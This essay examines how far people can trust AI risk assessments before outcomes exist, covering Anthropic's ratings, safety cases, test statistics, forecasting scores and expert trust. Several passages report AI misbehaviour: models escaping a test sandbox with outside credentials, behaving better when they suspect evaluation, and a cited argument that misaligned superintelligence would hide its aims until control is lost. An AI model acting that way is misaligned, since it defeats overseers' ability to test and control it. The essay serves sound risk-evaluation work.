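# Standards for trusting AI risk assessments that cannot yet be checked against outcomes

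## What is an AI risk assessment, and why can some not be checked yet?

An AI risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of how likely an AI system is to cause some harm and how severe that harm would be. It can be a number, a rating, a finding about a threshold, or an argument of a hundred pages or more. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) write them about their own products, and governments, forecasters and academic researchers write them too. This idea of risk comes from product safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes it from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper also finds that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so fast. People who have to release, buy or regulate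 a model can't wait for that consensus, and they usually have to decide before events can show whether an assessment was right.

### One rating and its history

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos, the same underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. What would show that rating to be wrong?

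Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms on the scale of existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A year without such a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the risk is low, because most years would pass without one even if the true risk were several times what Anthropic thinks it is. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against a claim of low risk, though someone could still defend the claim by pointing out that a low risk is more than zero.

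Anthropic's risk rating changed during 2026, but not in response to a catastrophe. In February the company called the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". Its April update on Claude Mythos Preview put the overall risk at very low, but higher than for earlier models. On June 25 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the system card for Mythos 5, the document of test results released with the model, from "low" to "very low" to match another section of the card. By September 1, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared, the rating was "low rather than very low". The company attributed this change to its own increased uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

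Much of a risk assessment can be checked even while its outcome is unknown. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document of the same name, describes how Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The company had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen requests for dangerous content. No attack was needed to show that the earlier rating was unsound, because it rested on a false premise.

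### Four kinds of assessment

The simplest kind of AI risk assessment is a probability of catastrophe, such as "5% that AI causes human extinction before 2100". Anthropic's February report uses a relative measure. It gives a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of what would make sabotage a priority. If the baseline probability is *p* and the size of the harm is *H*, a 50% rise increases expected harm from *pH* to 1.5*pH*. The probability would go from 2% to 3%, or from 20% to 30%, depending on the baseline. People who agree on the proportion can therefore still disagree widely about how much danger the sabotage adds.

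A threshold finding is a judgement about whether a model has reached a defined level of capability. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached "CB-1", meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached "CB-2", the ability to functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Neither finding covers how likely anyone is to use the model for these purposes.

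Threshold findings are sometimes the easiest kind to check, but often it is unclear what result would cross the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi discusses the biology results for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work expert teams submitted would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic kept the model below the CB-2 threshold. The blogger agrees with that decision but asks what higher number would have changed it.

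A more precise threshold does not always make an assessment easier to check. Anthropic also asks whether its models have doubled the pace of its own AI research. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 22 reports that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. For Mythos 5.2, thezvi cites a point estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that nobody could confidently place the model below the threshold. Settling the question would require a record of how fast Anthropic would have moved without its models, which will never exist.

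An overall risk rating combines the likelihood of a harm, its severity and the developer's safeguards in a word or short phrase. Anthropic's February report rated four threats this way, from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical and biological weapons. The company considers both the marginal risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and the absolute risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Readers need to know which of these a "low" rating refers to. Unless the assessor also gives a range of probabilities for "low", it is hard to say whether three disasters after a hundred such ratings would be a bad record.

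The fullest kind of risk assessment is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, describe a safety case's justification as claims, argument and evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has much of this structure. Its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and it has four supports, including experience with earlier Anthropic models. Claim 7 is that the company has thought of enough threats. Readers who doubt the rating can identify which step of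 the argument they doubt, which they could not do if the report gave only a rating of "low".

### Why the outcome may be missing

Several separate things can keep an outcome out of reach, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes a risk assessment cannot be checked yet because it concerns a system that does not exist and so cannot be tested. The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated the S-1, its filing for prospective investors, to acknowledge that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. In the passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic bases this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The threshold allows either basis, since its wording is "observe or expect".

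The harm may also be rare. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year and another puts it at 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% on the first estimate and about 90% on the second, so ten such years would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

Irreversible harm poses a separate problem, even when the harm is likely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone. Barrett and colleagues reconstruct the book's case as four sub-claims, the last of which is that humanity would get no second attempt after the first lethal failure. On this account, the misaligned system would also hide its aims until people had lost control, so there would be no usable warning. Waiting for the outcome would then mean suffering the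 harm that the assessment was meant to help people avoid.

Precautions also make risk assessments harder to check, because they change the outcome. If an assessor warns that a model could help someone make a known weapon, the developer adds filters, and no attack follows, outsiders can't tell whether the warning was right and the filters worked or there was never much danger. Anthropic's CB-1 finding has this problem, since the company released Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards in place. Reassuring ratings are also hard to check, because they usually assume that the safeguards work, and the classifier gap shows that safeguards can fail unnoticed.

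A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and most could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Some of the improvement might come from better recognition of tests, and nobody can tell how much from the percentages alone. Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, transcript reviews, outside testers and research into the model's internal workings,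 which should help somewhat.

Mythos 5.2 exists, so its rating at least escapes the problem of the unbuilt system. It is exposed to all the rest.

### What an evaluator can check

How much this matters depends on what remains to be examined. Barrett and colleagues sort cases by "epistemic access", the means of evaluating a claim in time to inform the decision. In practice, they ask whether the system exists and whether people can observe and test it. They do this as part of a larger method for examining whether decision-makers understand what they are approving. The sorting yields four regimes.

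| Regime | What the evidence attaches to | What an evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testable system | Measurements, tests and operating experience of the system itself | The answer, as right or wrong within a stated tolerance |
| 2. Partly testable system | Direct evidence within the tested conditions; beyond them, similar systems, components, past operation and mature theories of extrapolation | Part of the answer, with the remaining doubt made explicit |
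| 3. Unbuilt system of a known kind | Predecessors, analogues, components, mature theory and established engineering practice | Whether the argument is reasonable and justifiable, given precedent and theory |
| 4. Unprecedented system | Analogy, historical base rates of comparable transitions, structural and theoretical argument | The quality of the reasoning, and of the process that produced agreement |

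Which regime applies seems to depend on the question as much as on the system. How often Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox in those 1,800 scenarios is close to a regime 1 question, because someone with the model and the scenarios could rerun them and compare the results. Whether it would break out of a customer's network next spring is a regime 2 question, because the answer depends on conditions that no tester has covered. How Anthropic's next model will affect the pace of research looks like a regime 3 question.

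There is some hope for Regime 3. Barrett and colleagues point out that licensing authorities routinely make high-stakes decisions about systems that do not exist yet. They can do so because they can check the argument for a system against its predecessors, evidence about its components and mature theory. Frontier AI has plenty of predecessors, but it is much less clear that it has mature theory, given the lack of consensus that Ziosi and colleagues describe.

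The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe falls in regime 4. Evidence still exists in this regime, but it supports the claim about the system only indirectly, through theories and analogies. Experts dispute the theories, and experience cannot settle the conclusion or the argument for it. Evaluation becomes something like peer review, in which an evaluator can ask whether the reasoning is good and whether the people who agree reached their agreement in a way that deserves respect.

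Barrett and colleagues advise decision-makers to move a case towards regime 2 where they can, by adding controls around the system or by deploying it gradually and learning as they go. This is sensible for a coding agent in a factory, but it works only if early failures are survivable, and people dispute whether they would be with superintelligence.

### Trust, reliance, belief and acceptance

A hospital administrator must decide whether to let Mythos 5.2 search the hospital's software for flaws, and she has little to go on except its risk rating of "low". She believes the rating if she thinks it is true. She accepts it if she uses it as a basis for action or further work, which she can do without believing it. She relies on it if her plans will go badly if the rating is wrong, and she may do that only because she has no alternative. Trust is reliance on the assessor's word, and it is justified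 when her reasons for it bear on whether that word is likely to be correct. Anthropic's practice of publishing its own errors might be such a reason, but the volume of its documents is not.

She also has to separate believing an expert from doing what the expert recommends. Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, calls the first epistemic trust and the second recommendation trust. He distinguishes both from practical trust, which is staking something important on how a person will behave, as parents do with a babysitter. His main example is a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer who accepts what her doctor tells her about the disease and the treatments without checking it elsewhere. The doctor recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, with months of harsh side effects. The patient has recently divorced and gone back to work, and she suspects the doctor has underestimated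 how much the job matters to her. She can reasonably decline to defer to the doctor on the treatment while still trusting the doctor on the facts.

On Bennett's account, recommendation trust therefore also requires the patient to have good reason to think that the doctor has good reason to believe the advice fits the patient's values. The doctor must understand those values but need not share them. Bennett considers the objection that values also shape factual testimony, since an epidemiologist must decide whether overestimating infections is worse than underestimating them. He grants much of this, but replies that someone can agree with the values behind a forecast and still reject the policy that the forecaster draws from it.

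Anthropic's February report takes this step. After giving its ratings, it concludes that the company's continued development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep Anthropic in a position to do several potentially beneficial things. A reader could believe every rating and still reject the conclusion, for instance because she puts less weight on those benefits. The objection about values is probably stronger here than in epidemiology, since a word like "low" can easily imply a view about how much risk is tolerable.

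The administrator cannot check the rating against its outcome, whether she is deciding what to believe or what to do, so she needs other reasons to trust it. One possible source is the community of people who work on such assessments. They share some criteria for a good assessment, criticise each other's attempts and eventually let certain claims stand. Can that process justify trust in a judgement about AI risk before the outcome is known? If so, how much of the assessment has to be open, and to whom?

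## How far can testing and forecasting records go?

The most direct reasons to trust a risk assessment would be many trouble-free tests of the system or a long record of good forecasts by the assessor. Both are good reasons when the harm is common, but when it is rare they require a great deal of data, and we can estimate roughly how much.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a developer runs *n* trials of a system and none fails. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would make this chance less than 5%, so the upper limit on *p* is the value at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*.

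Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

Lowering the 95% upper limit on the failure rate to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in *n* trials raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so reaching one in 10,000 then takes about 47,000 trials. The limit is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it in further calculations to be conservative can backfire. A drug given to 300 patients without trouble would count as ten times riskier than a rival given to 3,000 without trouble, even if chemists had excellent reasons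 to think both harmless.

The most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the same formula, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similarly impractical figure by a different method. For an observer who knows only that a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, they put the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A system that has run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years, therefore has only a 50% chance of running for another billion without failing.

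An observer who has information besides the test results can be more confident, but nearly all of that confidence comes from the other information. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand hours. The observer essentially has to believe, before the test begins, that the system meets the goal. Littlewood and Strigini accept strong prior beliefs that have a scientific foundation, and they spend much of their paper looking for such a foundation.

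One possible basis for trust is the developer's record with earlier products. If all *n* of them succeeded and the observer initially knew nothing about their success rate, the expected probability that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Anthropic's argument about misalignment relies partly on experience with its earlier models. After nine safe models, the formula would give the tenth a 10/11 chance of being safe, and so about a 9% chance of being unsafe. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the tenth model resembles the other nine and that somebody knows the nine were safe.

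Redundancy can make a system much more reliable if its parts fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three separately written programs that vote on each output. Each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail together is about one in 100 million per hour. If they don't, it could be as high as about one in 100. Establishing independence by experiment would require measuring joint failures, which are as rare as the system failures that couldn't be measured. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written in isolation tend to fail on the same ones. A developer who adds a classifier on top of a model's trained refusals should worry about this too, since a request disguised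 well enough to get past one may well get past the other.

### Why AI models are harder to test than the formula suggests

AI developers do have the big advantage that software is cheap to copy. Butler and Finelli calculated that waiting for one failure of a system that fails once in ten billion hours would take 1,141,550 years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of the expensive systems they had in mind. A million copies of a language model would together run for three billion hours in about four months.

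In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. But this mostly shifts the doubt to whether the test set-up is faithful and whether the method for deciding what counts as a failure is reliable. They also complain that other people credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, when they never proposed one. How far a test can go depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

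AI tests are already large enough to detect common harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security vendor's research lab, points out that 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to rule out a 1% harm rate at the 5% significance level. Most of the eight public test suites in the paper have more prompts than that. But if the harm rate were one in 10,000, even the largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, would produce no harmful responses 81% of the time.

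These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but they usually aren't, because test writers produce many variations on a few templates. The standard correction divides the number of prompts, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 30,000 prompts provide as much evidence as roughly 8,800 independent ones. Prompts from human attackers count for even less. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the result of the last, has run one trial.

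Dependence also matters in deployment. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden factor is present in a fraction *r* of campaigns, and an agent succeeds at every step when it is present and fails at every step otherwise. When each step is tested separately from a fresh start, the agent succeeds with probability *r*. If *r* is 1%, an assessor who assumed the steps were independent would put the chance of completing two without a failure at *r*², or 0.01%, but the true chance is still 1%.

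Their main result concerns dangerous tasks with several steps, which evaluators often test by starting the agent from a prepared position at each step. Suppose there are four steps and the agent fails all ten trials of each. If every failure in the real world sends the agent back to the beginning, then at 97.5% confidence it can make at least 169 attempts at individual steps before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results allow only 10 attempts. Both figures also assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened beforehand, and the test does not check this.

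Test prompts may also differ from those in real use. Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries were ordinary ones, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent attackers. Whatever the size of this difference, a clean result limits the failure rate only for the kind of prompt tested, unless something links that kind to others. The rise in suspected evaluations with Mythos 5.2 matters because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass a billion tests and still fail in real use.

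In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) treats aviation's one-in-a-billion figure as only an analogy for AI, because AI alignment lacks base rates, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions. The possible inputs to a general-purpose model are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests could cover them.

Some researchers try to estimate how often rare behaviour will occur without waiting to see it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that harmful outputs too rare to notice in testing would still occur at the scale of deployment. It estimates their frequency using a deliberately unsafe version of the model. Building that version requires the model's weights, which most outsiders don't have. The method also relies on another language model to judge which outputs count as misbehaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language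 Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small sets of queries to deployments too large to test, assuming that past queries are representative of future ones. Both approaches seem useful, but they replace some of the missing trials with assumptions that also need to be justified.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against extinction probabilities

Nobody can run trials of human extinction, so any estimate of its probability has to come from another source. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no good source exists. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise but object to governments using them to justify burdensome restrictions, because a government owes the people it restricts an explanation that goes beyond someone's hunch.

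A forecaster could try to justify an estimate with a reference class, the set of past cases on which the estimate is based. Insurers estimate drivers' accident risk this way. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates of accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI extinction, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

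A good theory can make up for a missing reference class. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones by modelling how frequency falls with size. For AI, the nearest equivalent is an attempt to guess the computing power that human-level AI would need from the computing power of the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider its assumptions much weaker than those about asteroids, and the result would provide no information about loss of control.

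Extrapolation without a theory easily goes wrong. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends the trend line from a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to a death toll equal to the whole human population, and gets a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. The blogger advises readers not to take this estimate seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude of deaths and the extrapolation covers another seven, so a slight bend in the line could lower the estimate a thousandfold or more.

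That leaves subjective probabilities, which vary widely. titotal cites a survey in which college graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. When the surveyors gave the same group examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. Experts' answers might vary less, but in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the high end of the AI experts' estimates was at least a hundred times the low end of the specialist forecasters'.

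Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these numbers are weak. They go too far in saying that the proposed reference classes provide no information, since they also say that uniqueness is a matter of degree. A poor reference class can still make some answers look less plausible than others. But a government can't use it to determine whether the risk is one in 100 or one in 100,000, which governments often need to know.

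### Two forecasters and a floor of 1%

A forecaster's record might make up for the missing explanation. Grading that record requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a score. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 1% forecast scores −4.6 if the event happens and −0.01 if it doesn't. The Brier rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The same 1% forecast scores 0.98 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

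Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F reports them exactly, and G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%. They say an examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule, for a 95% chance that F outscores G. They conclude that a tendency to overestimate rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

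G's floor, *ε*, is 0.01 here, and only questions with a true probability below *ε* separate the two forecasters. Averaged over all questions, F's expected advantage is about *ε*²/4 under the logarithmic rule and *ε*³/3 under the Brier rule. The number of questions needed is 2.7 times the variance of the difference between the two scores on a question, divided by the square of the advantage. (The 2.7 is the square of 1.645, which corresponds to a one-sided 95% chance.) If the forecasters answer different questions, the luck in both their scores counts as noise, and the variance is about 0.5 for the logarithmic rule and 0.08 for Brier. The test then needs roughly two billion questions under the logarithmic rule and two trillion under Brier. Narayanan and Kapoor left out the constants, so on their own assumptions they were too optimistic about how many questions are needed.

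But an examiner could give both forecasters the same questions. Their scores would then be identical on every question with a true probability of 1% or more, and most of the noise would disappear. The variance of the difference between their scores would fall to about *ε*²/4 under the logarithmic rule and *ε*⁴/3 under Brier, so the examiner would need about 11/*ε*² or 8/*ε*² questions, respectively. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, the examiner would need only about 11/*ε* or 8/*ε*.

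| What the forecasters answer | Logarithmic rule | Brier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, with the constants kept | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all about rare events | 1,100 | 800 |

So we can detect when a forecaster never goes below 1%. For very rare events, the surgeons' rule is an even quicker check. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, 1% was probably too high.

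Much of the argument still holds. A thousand questions about rare events is a lot for one person, and a lower floor requires many more. If G never goes below one in 10,000, the examiner needs about 110,000 questions, all about events rarer than that. The outcomes also have to be independent, and disasters often aren't, since one war can cause a dozen events on the list. Most importantly, the exercise would show only that G exaggerates the probability of rare events that people can score. Showing that G exaggerates the probability of extinction would take a further argument.

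There is some reason to suspect that people have such floors. The blogger titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, out of humility, gives a 5% chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The friend has mistaken ignorance about an event for a reason to think it fairly likely. titotal puts the scientific figure at about 1 in 14,000.

### Does the logarithmic rule favour high estimates?

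Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that the logarithmic scoring rule makes it rational for an uncertain forecaster to report the high end of their range. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty and can never recover, while overestimating a rare event brings only a small penalty each time.

The logarithmic rule doesn't reward exaggerating small risks, because it is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* = *p*. For a rare event, reporting *c* times the true belief lowers the expected score by about *p*(*c* − 1 − ln *c*). That is 6.7*p* for overstating the risk tenfold and 1.4*p* for understating it tenfold. A forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens,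 but among nonzero forecasts, overstating a small risk tenfold lowers the expected score nearly five times as much as understating it tenfold.

A forecaster may think it equally likely that the true chance of an event is one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100. A proper scoring rule then gives her a reason to report the mean, about 0.34%, rather than her middle estimate of 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that proper rules elicit the mean, and suggest that the median might be closer to what people intuitively mean by a true belief. But 0.34% is the probability of the event given everything she believes, and it is the right number to multiply by the size of the harm. As they say, the high end of her range dominates the mean. That would be a bias only if she had no good reason to include one in 100, and the scoring rule can't show whether she did.

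If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to penalize a forecaster for giving too low a probability. A forecaster who cared only about scores that somebody could award would therefore say 0%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves doubt that people respond to the scoring rule on questions that won't resolve for decades.

### What the forecasters' defenders reply

People who work on forecasting have replied that everybody makes predictions about AI risk, and that numbers are just a clearer way to make them. On this view, calling the risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor are open to this objection because they write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

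Their essay answers that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom, who must justify the estimate behind the restriction. Meanwhile, it argues, governments should choose policies that help across a wide range of risk levels, including negligible ones. The burden-of-proof argument is a claim about political legitimacy, so forecasting data can't refute it. Its weakness is that declining to act also implies an estimate. A government that refuses to spend $1 billion to remove a risk of $1 trillion in damage is behaving as if the probability were below 0.1%. Governments don't need to settle on a probability if a policy is good at every plausible one. The hard cases are policies that are worth adopting only if the risk is high.

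The defenders also value how forecasts change with events more than the headline number. Knowing how someone's estimates would change lets an examiner check them for consistency without waiting for the outcome. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled attack on a national power grid at one in 100. The attack could then raise the extinction estimate to one in 10,000 at most, and only if every path to extinction ran through such an attack. If the same person expects to say one in 1,000 after an attack, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, although passing this check would not show that the numbers were right.

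Both camps think that forecasters can build a useful record on nearer questions about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of capability milestones and economic effects, provided that the questions are clear enough to score and broad enough to matter. They agreed with a 96% forecast on the website Metaculus for "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. The defenders would also trust someone less on catastrophe if AI progress kept surprising that person. This inference is fair when the person dismisses the risk because they expect AI to stall, but it is much weaker when the dispute is about whether people could keep control of a very capable system, because two forecasters can agree on every milestone and still disagree about that.

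## When does expert agreement give an outsider reason to believe?

When two forecasters with equally good records disagree about whether people could keep control of a very capable system, an outsider has to choose between them on other grounds. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. A physicist can evaluate another physicist by comparing his claims with her own opinions, but a novice has no opinions in the field, or none she trusts enough to use. Goldman argues that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim may still have reasons to think those reasons are good. He is replying to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind.

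### The novice's evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who assess expertise, including degrees and other credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- track records

A novice can't easily use the experts' arguments directly, because most of the premises are specialist claims that she can't check. But she can use them indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Goldman admits that this is a delicate judgment, since a well-coached witness can also sound quick and smooth. The novice can often find out about the experts' interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared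 with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence for deciding which experts to trust. One of his examples is the prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Today only someone with special knowledge can tell whether it is true, but on that day anyone there will be able to. If an expert keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that the expert knows something she doesn't, without becoming an expert herself. Once she has verified a few experts this way, she can extend some trust to the people they train or vouch for.

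Nobody has a track record of being right about whether humanity will keep control of superintelligent machines, so nobody can inherit credibility from someone who has one. Goldman treats verified track records as a foundation for counting experts and trusting their credentials, so the lack of them weakens those kinds of evidence too.

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), Elizabeth Anderson argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily judge the experts on global warming. She ranks expertise on a scale from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to leaders in the relevant field. She counts conflicts of interest and a history of misleading statements against an expert's honesty, and considers experts irresponsible if they avoid peer review or repeat a claim without answering the objections to it. In her view,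 laypeople should accept what the great majority of trustworthy experts agree on, even if a few dissent, and suspend judgement if there is no such agreement yet.

Outsiders can use Anderson's ranking only if they know which field a question belongs to. That is fairly clear for global warming but much less clear for AI risk. A leading machine-learning professor may never have studied how a model could escape control. Other researchers study this full time and lead their own field, but some machine-learning professors consider that field unsound. An outsider who ranks the professor above these researchers has already taken a side in the dispute over whose expertise is relevant.

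Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects more generally that applying criteria like these well requires the expertise that the novice lacks. In a persistent dispute, both sides usually have good debaters and excellent credentials. Climate sceptics accuse the majority of groupthink, and a novice could answer them only if she knew how much climate scientists ought to rely on each other. All scientists rely on each other heavily, and the right amount varies even between subfields. Track records can mislead as well. If a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the brakes then work, you know that he can replace brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if an AI developer adds safeguards and then sees no attack, you don't know that the safeguards were needed.

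Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts make claims about a field outside their own, and they treat it as a reason to discount those claims. Levy thinks a novice who judges between experts does much the same thing with less skill. He accepts that people use criteria for judging between experts, but he thinks they use them to extend trust they already have, for instance from a university to its graduates. People who start by trusting the wrong institutions can apply the criteria just as carefully and end up further from the truth.

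Levy is probably right about disputes in which one side skilfully imitates expertise. But an outsider can start with an easier question, whether the experts agree at all. She doesn't need training in machine learning to notice that one respected researcher's probability is a hundred times another's. Levy proposes changing the conditions in which people decide whom to trust, so that the signs of trustworthiness match reliability better. He compares this to the trade associations and stock exchanges that developed when buyers could no longer know sellers personally.

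### What another expert's agreement adds

Suppose a group of experts would agree on a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. By Bayes' rule, their agreement multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.8/0.1, or 8. An outsider who started at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, should move to odds of 2 to 1, or about 67%. If the experts would have agreed with probability 0.6 even if the claim were false, the multiplier is only about 1.3, and she should move to 25%. She sees the same agreement in both cases, so she has to find out how likely the experts would have been to agree if the claim were false.

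Goldman uses the same rule to work out what a second expert adds to a first. Let X and Y stand for the two experts' belief in a claim H. The multiplier for their joint belief is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

The first fraction is the value of X's belief alone, and the second is what Y's belief adds. If Y believes whatever X believes, as a guru's blind follower would, the second fraction is 1/1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y goes along with X 40% of the time, regardless of whether X is right, because 0.4/0.4 is also 1. Y's agreement counts only if Y is less likely to go along with X when X is wrong than when X is right. Y might, for example, have done a separate experiment, or searched X's reasoning for flaws and found none.

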